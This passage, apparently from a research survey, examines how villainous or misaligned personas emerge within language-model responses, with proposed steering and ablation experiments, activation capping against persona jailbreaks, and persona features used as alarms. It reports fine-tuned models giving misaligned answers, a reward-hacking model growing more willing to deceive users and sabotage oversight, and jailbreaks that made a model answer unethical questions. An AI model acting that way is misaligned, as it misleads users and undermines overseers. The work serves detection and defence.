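If the fixed-character explanation is correct, the model determines who is speaking while it processes the prompt, so the feature should reach full strength at the turn boundary and stay level during the response. GPT-4o's "assistant persona" latent is consistent with this explanation because it peaks on the last token before the reply.

According to the accumulation explanation, every token the model writes is evidence about the speaker. A menacing sentence makes it more likely that the speaker is a villain, so the feature's activation rises as menacing text builds up.

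On the local-content explanation, the feature responds only to the current word or clause. Its activation rises when a sentence is cruel and falls when the next one is about the weather, so any upward trend over the response would come from the text getting crueller.

The fixed-character explanation is incomplete if one prompt produces both good and bad answers. All samples from a prompt share the same state at the turn boundary, because sampling hasn't started yet. In Vetter and colleagues' fine-tuned models, only a minority of answers were misaligned. Unless each question produced only good answers or only bad ones, the difference between them arose after the boundary. The boundary state can set how likely a villainous character is, but the sampled words must determine whether it appears in a particular response.

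Two studies of personality features give the local-content explanation some support. In text that the researchers supplied, *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) and *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) both found that SAE features for personality traits fire on trait-related words and at boundaries such as commas and full stops. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, the conscientiousness feature often peaked near the end of a sequence, which the researchers interpret as a response to the meaning of the whole preceding clause. The feature separated high- from low-conscientiousness texts just as well after the researchers had rewritten the vocabulary and syntax, so it responds to more than particular words. But the meaning of a clause is still local, and a feature that sums up each clause and then resets would rise and fall repeatedly with no overall trend.

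### Accumulating evidence in log-odds

Suppose the model treats a response as the work of one of two characters, the Assistant $A$ or a villain $V$. Let $q_t$ be the probability it gives the villain after $t$ tokens. By Bayes' rule, each new token multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two characters give it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

$$\log\frac{q_t}{1-q_t} = \log\frac{q_0}{1-q_0} + \sum_{s=1}^{t}\log\frac{P_V(x_s \mid x_{<s})}{P_A(x_s \mid x_{<s})}.$$

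Each term in the sum is the evidence from one token, measured in nats. If a token contributes 0.1 nats, the villain is about 10.5% more likely than the Assistant to produce it.

If the villain starts at odds of 1 to 99, the log-odds are $-\ln 99 = -4.6$. If each token adds 0.1 nats, the odds become even when $0.1N = 4.6$, or after about $N = 46$ tokens. The log-odds rise linearly, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve, passing 10% at token 24 and 90% at token 68.

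Constant evidence per token is probably too generous, because a fifth insult says less about the speaker than the first. If the total evidence grows as $0.1N^{0.7}$ instead, even odds come at

$$N = \left(\frac{4.6}{0.1}\right)^{1/0.7} \approx 237 \text{ tokens},$$

and the climb from 10% to 90% takes from token 94 to token 414. The exponent of 0.7 is only illustrative, but it shows how much the length of the responses matters. With these numbers the villain's probability is still below 5% at token 50, where Danilov and colleagues' Gemma samples ended.

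The curve also depends on the starting odds. If fine-tuning raises them to 1 to 9, the odds become even after 22 tokens if each token adds the same amount of evidence, or after 83 if each adds less than the last. If the prompt has already made the villain 99% probable, the probability is flat from the first token. A flat curve is therefore poor evidence against accumulation unless the outcome was uncertain when the response began.

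Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a model of this kind to real behaviour. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of a user asking whether a statement was something it would say. The answers were those of a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist or someone who believes life has no meaning. They then measured the probability that the next answer would match the same persona, and fitted

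$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $b$ the initial log-odds, $\gamma$ the rate of evidence and $\alpha$ the discount for repetition. The term $a\,m$ is the effect of steering with strength $m$, which changes the starting point and so shifts the curve left or right.

The probability followed a sigmoid in $N^{1-\alpha}$. For steering strengths left out of the fit, predicted and measured values had a correlation of 0.98. The formula also worked well for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. The 70B model began to match the persona after only a few examples.

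This is good evidence that support for a character adds up in log-odds when someone else supplies the text, but the experiment did not test text the model writes itself. Its $N$ counts question-and-answer examples rather than tokens, and every example agreed with the persona, whereas a model writing freely can shift back towards the Assistant. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over many sequences of examples, so a single sequence may have switched more abruptly than the fitted curve.

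Their theory assumes that the log-odds are a linear function of how much of the character's direction is present in the residual stream. If that holds for a persona latent, its projection should begin to rise at the first villainous token, while its activation stays at zero until the projection passes the SAE's threshold. The activation may therefore appear suddenly after the projection has been rising for dozens of tokens.

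### Why the average can stay flat

When a model writes its own text, the evidence it reads depends on what it already believes. If it gives the villain probability $q$, its distribution for the next token is a mixture of what the two characters would write:

$$M(x) = q\,P_V(x) + (1-q)\,P_A(x).$$

Suppose the model samples token $x$ from this mixture and then updates by Bayes' rule. The new probability is $q' = q\,P_V(x)/M(x)$. Averaging over all the tokens it might have sampled gives

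$$\mathbb{E}[q'] = \sum_x M(x)\,\frac{q\,P_V(x)}{M(x)} = q\sum_x P_V(x) = q.$$

So each token may raise or lower the villain's probability, but the expected probability after the token equals the probability before it. Repeating the argument shows that this holds for any number of tokens. A process with this property is called a martingale.

A small example shows how this fits with large changes in single responses. The villain persona starts with a probability of 10%. At each step, the model writes either a cruel word or a kind one. The villain picks the cruel word 80% of the time, and the Assistant 20%.

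| First two words | Share of responses | Villain's probability after two words |
|---|---|---|
| Both cruel | 10% | 64% |
| One of each | 32% | 10% |
| Both kind | 58% | 0.7% |
| All responses | 100% | 10% |

The responses have begun to polarise, but their average probability has not changed. If the characters' styles stay different, the polarisation continues until nearly every response has a probability close to 0 or 1. The share of responses that end near 1 equals the starting probability.

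If the villain's probability starts at 1%, about one response in a hundred becomes the villain's, and at most two in a hundred ever reach a probability of 50%. Suppose we freeze each response when its probability first reaches 50%. The average across all responses must still be 1%, so at most 2% of them can be frozen there. The earlier figure of 46 tokens therefore describes the rare response in which the villain's words keep coming. In most responses the evidence favours the Assistant.

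Someone who plots only the misaligned responses will see a rise even when the average across all responses is flat. In the example, the responses with two cruel words go from 10% to 31% to 64%. The character does gain strength over time in those responses, but the researcher picked them because of how they turned out, so the plot doesn't show whether writing tends to make the model more villainous.

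The flat average doesn't rule out self-reinforcement within a response. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes "auto-suggestive delusions", in which a sequence model draws wrong conclusions from its own actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that is uncertain who wrote a research paper and picks "Maxwell" at random. The claim that Maxwell is the author is then part of its input at the next step, and the model treats it as evidence. A menacing word chosen by chance can reinforce itself in the same way. But under the mixture model, a kind word chosen by chance has the opposite effect, and the two effects cancel across all samples.

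The result also applies only to the probability, and an SAE doesn't output a probability. The table uses the 1% villain example again, with each token giving an average of 0.1 nats of evidence for whichever character is writing. It shows approximate averages over all responses for three quantities a researcher might plot.

| Average over all responses | Token 0 | Token 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Villain's probability | 1% | 1% |
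| Log-odds | −4.6 | −14.4 |
| Log-odds where positive, otherwise zero | 0 | 0.05 |

The log-odds fall because 99% of the responses move steadily towards the Assistant. The last row, which behaves like an SAE activation with a threshold, rises because it excludes those responses and reflects only the growing certainty of the few villains. So the mean projection of a persona feature could fall while its mean activation rises, with no change in how often the model becomes a villain.

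### What breaks the flat average

The proof holds only if the model samples from its own mixture, and a low sampling temperature breaks this condition. A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales the results, which favours tokens that were already likely. In the cruel-or-kind example, this lowers the chance of a cruel first word from 26% to 11% and the villain's expected probability from 10% to 5.8%.

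Low temperature can also make the villain more likely to appear. Suppose the villain always opens with the same word, while the Assistant chooses evenly among 20 others. If the villain has a 10% probability, his opening word also has 10%, and each of the Assistant's has 4.5%. A model that always picks the most probable token will then open as the villain every time. Discarding improbable tokens before sampling, which many chat services do, can distort the average in similar ways.

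The proof also assumes that one character writes the entire response. Characters in fiction often turn out to be villains, and a model may have learned that a speaker can change partway through a text. If the Assistant has a 0.1% chance of turning into a villain at each token and the villain never turns back, a villain will be writing 18% of responses by token 200. The feature's average activation rises even though nothing in the earlier text made the villain more likely.

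Finally, models may not update as Bayes' rule requires. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) showed models a series of coin flips and let them continue it. If the martingale property holds, the expected share of heads should be the same early and late in the continuation. After 50 observed flips, most of the models largely passed this kind of check on continuations of 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent on continuations of 100 flips. Falck and colleagues point out that small errors add up over a long sample. A 1% chance of an error at each step becomes a 22% chance of at least one error over 25 steps and 63% over 100.

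They also suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coin flips than the largest GPT-3 model. Chat models have since had much more of this training, which rewards good answers rather than accurate predictions of text. The models tested on coin flips are old and the task doesn't involve characters, so the size of any violation in a current model is an open question.

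Evidence from reasoning points towards entrenchment. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a judge model rate how strongly a response supported a claim at the start of its reasoning and again at the end. They then fitted

$$b_{\text{end}} - b_{\text{start}} = \beta_1\, b_{\text{start}} + \beta_0,$$

where $b$ is the rated belief between 0 and 1. Under the martingale property $\beta_1$ is zero. A positive value means that responses which start with a stronger belief tend to move further in its favour. He and colleagues found that later beliefs were consistently predictable from earlier ones in forecasting questions, debates about values and reviews of academic papers, across several model families. If characters behave like beliefs, a response that starts slightly villainous would become more so than the mixture model allows. But the ratings describe what the text expresses,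 and a belief about an election is not a persona.

The same regression could test a persona feature, using its estimated probability at tokens 20 and 200 in place of the two beliefs. Noise would bias the slope downwards, because an unusually high estimate at token 20 is partly due to chance and will tend to be followed by a lower one. Averaging over a window of tokens at each end would reduce this bias.

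### What turn-by-turn measurements show

The closest study of an SAE persona feature over time is a pilot by Danilov and colleagues. They had Qwen-3.7 Max play the user in ten-turn conversations with Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Twelve conversations began with an emotional message and twelve with a neutral one. For each turn they recorded one value of the model's immersive-simulation feature.

In the emotional conversations, Gemma's feature was active from the first reply and stayed at about the same level. Llama's feature started at zero, reached its average role-play level by the fourth turn and then levelled off. Neither feature activated much in the neutral conversations.

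The design weakens the case for reading Gemma's instant entry as a fixed character and Llama's climb as accumulation. The researchers chose the emotional prompts because they had already produced theatrical replies or strong activations in the single-turn data, where Llama's feature never fired. Gemma was therefore almost certain to start high. The simulated user was told to keep up the emotional tone, so each turn of Llama's conversations added new emotional text from the user as well as from Llama. The plotted Llama values were also measured at the turn boundary, before the reply begins, so they show that the mode was building up between replies but not whether it grew within one.

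Lu and colleagues measured drift along their Assistant Axis in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four domains. Models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The measurements were averaged over each turn, so they can't show whether drift increases within a single reply.

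Lu and colleagues also tested how much the user's messages account for the model's position on the axis. The text of the latest message alone predicted much of the variation in where the next reply fell ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77), but little of the change from the previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). If the effects of successive messages added up, the latest message should predict that change fairly well. They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where it was before, which counts against a simple build-up across turns. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a message about grief or code also indicates what kind of conversation came before it, and the user's words partly respond to the model's.

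Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, examined a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B gradually comes to describe itself as conscious. They write that the model's position on the Assistant Axis fluctuates within a range from token to token. But the trace they print averages over each turn, so it can't show whether the position tended to rise or fall during a reply.

Their comparison of user and model turns is more informative. They held the model near the Assistant while it wrote its replies but not while it read the user's messages. The values on the user's tokens barely changed from the original conversation. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the axis describes the user during user turns and the model's character only while the model writes. If so, a curve that includes the user's messages mixes two speakers. The model's character can still persist across user turns, since editing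 the stored activations from earlier replies changed how the model described itself in a later one.

Demir's Persona Explorer (2026) comes closest to providing the missing plot. It applies an SAE with about 65,000 features to layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B and displays the drift transcripts from the Assistant Axis work. The turns visibly move away from the Assistant in SAE feature space as well, and the interface has a token-level view. But this was a five-week project, and its published summary gives no figures for change within a reply. Lu and colleagues did not study Gemma 3, so it was presumably processing replies that another model had written.

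That last problem also affects behavioural studies. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations on long coding sessions and found substantial persona drift in some of them, mainly in how they described themselves and in their register. The study shows that a long transcript can change a model's usual manner, but because Claude had written the main session text, it does not show whether the models would drift as much on text of their own.

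### An experiment that would decide

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) already tracks an emotion direction at each token of a response, using the model's state when it produces that token. It measures the angle between the state and the direction rather than the projection, so a larger residual-stream norm doesn't inflate the values. The same procedure would work for a persona latent, with the latent's activation recorded as well.

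The Gemma 3 27B model that Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned on bad medical advice would suit this test, because about 35% of its answers were misaligned and it has a persona feature with a known causal effect. A researcher could sample 200 answers to each of several questions at temperature 1, without discarding improbable tokens. An unmodified model would be a poor choice, because if 1% of its answers were misaligned, each set of 200 would contain only about two.

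The first plot should include every sample, whether or not it went wrong, and show the spread as well as the average. Testing for a flat average requires converting the feature into a probability. A simple classifier can do this if it is trained on separate passages with known speakers and kept the same at every position. Fitting a new classifier at each token to predict how the response ends would make the average flat by construction. With 200 samples and a true rate of 35%, the standard error of the average is at most about 3.4 percentage points, so a rise from 35% to 45% would be easy to detect. Repeating the run at a lower temperature would show how much of any trend comes from sampling.

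Next, the researcher aligns the bad responses at the point where an annotator marked the start of misbehaviour, and compares them with good responses cut at the same token positions. A jump in activation at that point suggests that the feature is responding to local content, while a rise beforehand suggests that activation builds up over the response. Neither pattern is conclusive, because the researcher selected the responses by their outcome, and because marking the start a few tokens late can make a jump look like an early rise.

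To test whether the earlier text causes the rise, the researcher has to change that text. One way is to replace the first 50 tokens of a villainous answer with the first 50 of a good answer to the same question, and let the model continue from both the original and the replacement. Because the two openings are the same length, position alone can't explain a difference in activation between the continuations. Sampling many continuations from each opening also directly measures how strongly those 50 tokens affect the outcome.

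The swap alone can't show whether the feature tracks accumulated evidence or only recent text, because a villainous opening also makes the later text crueller. To separate the two, the researcher holds the recent text fixed by writing passages that consist of four 20-token sentences followed by the same 40 neutral tokens. Zero, one, two or all four of the sentences are villainous, and the rest are neutral. If the odds of the villain start at 1 to 99 and each villainous token adds 0.1 nats to the log-odds, the model's probability for the villain at the end should be 1%, 7%, 36% and 97%, respectively. A feature that follows only the recent text should give the same reading in all four cases.

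| Manipulation | Fixed character | Accumulation | Local content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same villainous reply after two different prompts | Two level curves | Two rising curves | One shared curve that follows the wording |
| Openings swapped, model continues | No change | Later values follow the new opening | Later values change only if the wording does |
| Last 40 tokens fixed, earlier text varied | No change | Higher after more villainous text | No change |

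The experiment needs control latents because the topic of earlier sentences can also affect later activations. After four sentences about poisoning a rival, a latent for violence may stay active through neutral text for reasons unrelated to the speaker. The experiment should record latents for violence, crime and sarcasm, and random latents that fire about as often as the persona feature. Some of the sentences in a villain's voice should be about harmless subjects, such as a swindler's sound gardening advice. If the persona feature strengthens over those sentences and the violence latent doesn't, the increase probably reflects the speaker rather than the topic.

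The same recordings can show whether the Assistant latents fall before the villain latents rise. For each response, the researcher finds when each latent crosses the midpoint between its usual levels in Assistant text and villain text and stays across for about ten tokens. A latent that fires rarely will seem to change late, because the change can't be detected until it fires. To correct for this, the researcher joins Assistant text to villain text at a known token and measures how long each latent takes to cross its midpoint. If the Assistant latent crosses three tokens before the villain latent in the spliced text and fifteen tokens before it in natural responses, the extra twelve tokens suggest that the Assistant persona weakens before the villain persona appears.

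## Changing the feature during a generation to test what it causes

A persona feature whose activation rises during a response may be causing what the model writes, or it may only be responding to words already written, and both cases give the same activation curve. For example, if the sampler happens to pick a cruel word and the next sentence is cruel as a result, a feature that only detects cruelty will also become more active.

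The steering experiments that identified these features show that adding the direction can produce the character, but not that the feature's natural rise did so in a particular response. Some directions also carry information without having much influence on behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studied a direction in Gemma 3 4B that represents whether a gain or loss was final or only on paper. Steering along it gave weak control over how much the model wagered, the behaviour it should have affected.

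### Steering in a window

A more direct test changes the latent for a limited stretch of the response and then stops. For a window $W$ of token positions,

$$x(t) \leftarrow x(t) + \alpha\, d_i \quad \text{if } t \in W,$$

and the residual stream is otherwise left alone. A researcher could take the first 50 tokens of an ordinary Assistant reply, steer tokens 51 to 100 towards a villain latent, and let the model continue unsteered to token 300. Annotators who cannot see the activations then judge tokens 150 to 300. The gap after the window keeps them from counting a sentence that the model began under steering.

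The comparison needs separate runs with no steering, with random latents at the same strength, and with a tone latent such as sarcasm. The strength $\alpha$ should bring the villain latent to about the level it reaches in natural villain text. Window length is also worth varying because, under the accumulation model with starting odds of 1 to 99 and 0.1 nats per villainous token, the villain's probability would be 11% after a 25-token window and 60% after 50 tokens.

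No published study seems to have run this test on a persona latent. In the closest study, *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered four Qwen 3 and OLMo 3 models with mean-difference directions. They started at the last token of the prompt and stopped after one or five tokens. The tasks covered safety, sentiment, politeness and the format of mathematical answers. Steering this briefly often kept much of the effect of steering every token, and it lowered the models' scores on knowledge and mathematics tests less.

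In one of Zhu and Zhu's examples, steering the last prompt token made the model open with "Sorry" and then refuse a request for drug-synthesis instructions. The opening word alone could explain the refusal, since a refusal usually follows an apology. The formatting tasks are harder to explain this way, because the model had to reason through a problem before writing the answer whose format the steering was meant to control. Still, the reasoning could have contained formatting that influenced the answer. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments cannot distinguish a lasting internal state from an effect carried by the generated text.

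### Text, stored attention values or the feature itself

A transformer can carry information from one token to later ones only through the text and the KV cache, which holds a key and a value for each token at every layer. The keys help determine how much attention each earlier token gets, and the values contain the information passed to later tokens. Steering alters the keys and values of the steered tokens, and they stay altered after steering ends. The feature's activation does not carry over directly, because the model computes it afresh at each token.

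Steering the output of layer 20, for example, changes the stored keys and values only at layers above 20. A later token's state at layer 20 depends on the text and on keys and values from layers 1 to 20, so if the steered latent stays high after steering stops, the text must be keeping it high. The altered cache may still have influenced which words the model chose. With the text held fixed, any effect of the cache will appear only in later layers and in the model's predictions, so the latent's own trajectory can't reveal it.

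To separate the two routes, the researcher can combine either kind of text with either kind of cache. Running the villainous text through the model without steering pairs that text with a clean cache, while running an ordinary text with steering on during the window pairs it with a steered cache. The model then continues from each combination without steering. The rates below are invented.

| Words in the window | Stored keys and values | Later text is villainous |
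|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 2% |
| Villainous | Clean | 30% |
| Ordinary | Altered by steering | 6% |
| Villainous | Altered by steering | 35% |

Here the words account for most of the persistence. If the third row were 30% and the second 6%, the character would persist mainly through the cache. If all four rows were near 2%, the character would depend on continued steering of the feature.

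Editing the cache can influence later text. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) steered output by changing only the stored values. In Qwen and Llama models, the middle third of the layers produced all or nearly all of this effect. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) also guided later tokens with a single edit to the keys and values after the model had processed the prompt. For personas, the best evidence is Beckmann and Butlin's finding that editing stored activations from earlier replies changed how Qwen later described itself. So the cache can carry a persona, but it is unknown how much the cache contributes after a short window of steering.

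To test whether the earlier text needs the latent to sustain the character, the researcher keeps the villainous words and holds the latent at its normal Assistant level from the end of the window onwards. If the character disappears, the latent helps the earlier words produce further villainy. If the character continues, the latent may only be responding to the text, or other latents may have the same effect.

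A character can also fade because the conversation leads the model to return to the Assistant persona. Lu and colleagues used a jailbreak to make Qwen 3 32B play a broker of insider information. After the user asked for enough practical explanations, the model's position on the Assistant Axis returned to the normal range. In half of the samples, it then refused to answer a question about obtaining a fake passport, though it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions. The continuation after a window should therefore cover several subjects, since a request for practical advice may end a character that a request for a story would sustain.

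### Summoning the Assistant during the user's turn

The four layer-9 features that replace a persona with the Assistant show how much the position of the window can matter. Danilov and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B with each of them. One produced a description of what portraying the character would feel like, another produced an explanation of how someone should play the character, and a third produced enthusiastic commentary about the Assistant itself. The fourth, feature 14298, replaced the reply with a list of further options.

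Steering every feature except 14298 still worked after the persona had replied, so the effect of those features doesn't come simply from corrupting the instruction that assigned the persona. The steering still had to overlap at least part of a later user message.

A plausible explanation is that these features affect how Gemma interprets a request. Gemma would then store the altered interpretation in the keys and values of the user's message, which it uses to generate the reply, so steering that began after the message would come too late. This suggests that a developer who notices a takeover at token 200 of a reply may not be able to use these features until the user writes again. But Danilov and colleagues give no success rates for the different windows, and the features may be unusual because they make the model comment on its task instead of carrying it out, so the result doesn't show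 that every persona feature works only during the user's turn.

### Why removing one latent often shows nothing

The four main interventions answer different questions.

| Intervention | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Steering every token | The direction can produce the character | Gives no information about timing |
| Steering in a window | A brief change has a lasting effect | Depends on strength and position |
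| Removing one latent | The character needs that latent | A null result is hard to interpret |
| Capping | The character needs the feature to leave its normal range | Depends on the threshold and layers |

One way to check whether a rising feature matters is to remove its latent by subtracting the latent's contribution, $x(t) \leftarrow x(t) - z_i(t)\,d_i$. In a preliminary check, Danilov and colleagues found that removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to, and they give two reasons for this.

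Feature splitting is one reason that steering with a latent can produce a character even when removing that latent doesn't suppress it. The concept is split across several latents, and the others stay active when one is removed. Suppose three latents each contribute 2 units of villainy, and the model writes as the villain whenever the total exceeds 3. Removing one latent leaves 4 units, so the model still writes as the villain. Adding 4 units through the same latent to an Assistant reply with none would also produce the villain. The latent contributes to the character in both cases.

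The model also represents the same information at several positions. If the researcher removes a villain latent at token 80, later layers can recover the character by attending to token 60 or to the turn boundary. Removing the latent only after its activation has begun to rise leaves all the evidence at earlier positions in place.

A better test removes a group of related latents at every token, including those in the prompt, and preferably at several layers. If the model still stays in character, that is fairly good evidence that the group only tracks the character without causing it. If removing even one latent makes the model drop the character, that is already evidence that the latent helps cause it, provided that removing random latents of similar size doesn't have the same effect.

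Danilov and colleagues instead used negative steering, which is much stronger than removal. For a latent with a peak activation of 100 and a current activation of 30, removal subtracts 30, while their method subtracts twice the peak, or 200. This pushes the model well past the point where the feature is absent, into a state that ordinary text might never produce.

### Steering too strongly

Strong steering in either direction can have effects unrelated to the feature's usual role. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shortened the mathematical reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B by adding a fixed direction at paragraph breaks. At full strength, the added vector had the same norm as the residual stream, and the model switched into Chinese in 37% of its responses to hard competition problems.

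Steering can also make responses longer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that one method, SwFC, moved activations much further along a trait's direction than two others, measured in standard deviations. At high strength, steering towards compassion with SwFC also lengthened responses from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens. In a persona experiment, longer responses would give the steered character more chances to appear, so comparisons should use the same token positions.

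Steering strengths are also hard to compare between windows. When steering covers every token, each new token is steered directly and also attends to earlier tokens that steering has already changed, so the effects can build up. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used steering factors of up to 3 on all tokens for both Gemma and Llama, but up to 50 for Gemma and 80 for Llama on the last prompt token alone. If steering a single token by a factor of 3 has no effect, the steering may be too weak.

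Zhu and Zhu derived a way to match the two. If steering with strength $\lambda$ covers a set of positions $S$, the corresponding strength at a single position $j$ is

$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j},$$

where $a_i$ is the attention that a later token gives to position $i$. If the steered positions together receive 12% of the attention and position $j$ receives 4%, then $\beta = 3\lambda$. In OLMo 3 7B, this value gave the closest match in attention output of the strengths they tried. It does not guarantee the same behaviour, because steering every token also changes the states of the new tokens directly. The best use of the formula is to choose a sensible range of strengths to test.

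### Capping the Assistant Axis

Activation capping changes the residual stream only when it leaves a chosen range. Lu and colleagues applied it to the Assistant Axis with

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0),$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at one layer, $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest projection allowed. If $\tau = 4$ and the projection is 1, the formula adds $3v$ and brings it up to 4. A projection of 5 stays as it is.

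They set the cap's threshold, $\tau$, using 912,000 samples of the models answering questions as the Assistant and as other characters. Of the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, the 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. They report that the 25th percentile is close to the average projection of the Assistant's own responses. If so, the cap also adjusts many tokens in ordinary replies.

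Capping had to cover several layers at once to be useful. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 prompts that combined a persona jailbreak with a harmful question, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. It did not reduce overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved the scores.

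Many jailbreaks still worked with capping. Without it, they succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would leave 26% to 35%. Lu and colleagues seem to have chosen the layers and threshold using the same tests they report, so capping could do somewhat worse on new prompts.

The result is good evidence that movement along the axis contributes to harmful role-play. It doesn't show when that movement matters, because the cap applied at every token. Starting it at token 1 in some runs and token 100 in others would test whether the Assistant can recover after another character has begun to speak. For a persona latent, the equivalent is a ceiling $c$:

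$$x(t) \leftarrow x(t) - \max(z_i(t) - c,\, 0)\, d_i.$$

Capping the latent's activation at the top of its normal range removes only the excess, so it disturbs the model less than subtracting a fixed amount. Like removing the latent entirely, capping can fail if other latents represent the same persona.

### Deciding when to steer from the recent trajectory

A developer who wants to suppress a character can also use the model's state to choose which tokens to steer. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this while holding the direction, the strength and the share of steered tokens fixed. Each direction was the sum of the decoder directions of the ten SAE features whose activation differed most between target and neutral text.

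Their per-token rule, CFP, steers a token if its projection onto the desired direction is below a threshold. Their trajectory-aware rule, CLABS, also considers how far recent tokens have been from the target. It first expresses the projection in standard deviations, $\hat{s}_t$, and then computes

$$e_t = s^* - \hat{s}_t, \qquad \bar{e}_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar{e}_{t-1} + \beta e_t, \qquad p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar{e}_t.$$

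Here $s^*$ is the target level, $e_t$ is the shortfall at the current token, and $\bar{e}_t$ is its running average. CLABS steers the token with probability $p_t$, which is kept between 0 and 1. The constant $p_0$ sets the overall share of steered tokens.

The researchers used $\kappa_p = 1$, $\kappa_i = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.2$. If $p_0$ were zero, a sudden shortfall of 0.5 after on-target text would give a steering probability of 52%, rising towards 60% if the shortfall continued. The current token therefore has much more influence than earlier tokens, and the running average mostly reflects the last five tokens.

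The next table shows how much each part helped when Gemma 2 2B continued toxic prompts, with every rule steering about half the tokens. The reduction is the fall in a toxicity classifier's score. Lower perplexity means more fluent text, and the unsteered model's perplexity was 8.4.

| Rule for choosing tokens | Toxicity reduction | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Same probability at every token | 0.12 | 9.8 |
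| Running average only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current token only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both (CLABS) | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Choosing the right tokens doubled the effect compared with random steering, but most of that gain came from the current token. The history added 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for each of the two best rules, so its benefit is plausible but small.

Steering fewer tokens also did less harm to fluency. In a separate test on ordinary instructions, the same model had a perplexity of 23.0 without steering, 23.9 when CLABS steered half the tokens, and 41.2 when every token was steered.

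Eshraghi and colleagues tested CLABS on two base models for toxicity, fear and sadness, but not for personas. A persona can last for hundreds of tokens, so a version for personas would probably need a longer memory, and so a smaller $\beta$. CLABS is also less suitable than a fixed window for testing what a feature causes. It steers most when the model is already far from the target, so the steered and unsteered tokens differ before the intervention begins.

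## Using persona features as an alarm for takeover

An alarm makes a decision from a feature's activation, usually by comparing it with a threshold. It can flag a misaligned model, a bad response, or the token at which another character takes over. There is strong evidence that persona features can flag misaligned models, modest evidence that they can flag bad responses, and almost none that they can flag the token where a takeover happens. Noise explains part of the difference, because a test of a model can average over thousands of tokens, while a decision about one token depends on a few noisy readings.

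### Flagging a misaligned model

Wang and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had changed latent #10's mean activation on their 44 test prompts. This change perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. For the best latents, the average activation over any single test prompt was enough to classify a model accurately. These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers selected #10 partly for its rise in some of the same models.

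Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. The activation of latent #10 rose substantially when only 5% of the health advice or code (300 examples) was bad, though the model still scored 0% misalignment on the behavioural tests. Misaligned answers appeared only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Those zeros may have been misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. They then added a system prompt telling the model to format its answers as Python strings, which resembles the insecure-code training data. With 20% insecure code, 22.3% of answers were misaligned, and models trained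 on only 5% still gave some misaligned answers. So latent #10 may have been detecting misalignment that already existed but needed a trigger to appear. The comparison is indirect, because Dubiński and colleagues did not study SAE features and Wang and colleagues diluted the insecure code with secure code instead of chats.

#10 also gave an early warning in a model trained on reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how work is scored. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests. The model gave no misaligned answers on the main evaluation, but #10 was more active than in a comparison model that had learned not to cheat. It was less active than in the models trained on bad advice. An alarm would still have been justified, because other tests showed that the cheating model had become more willing to deceive users and sabotage oversight.

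Latent #10 is not strongly active in every model that gives harmful answers. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers and code written by people, some models became incoherent and occasionally gave bad advice. One of them, trained on harmless Python functions, told a user to urinate on the lawn every morning to "assert dominance" over a neighbour. Latent #10 was not very active in these models. The researchers think the cause is different from emergent misalignment, partly because good and bad human data had similar effects. Low activation is therefore the correct result if the alarm is meant to detect a malicious character, but it also means the alarm would miss some harmful advice.

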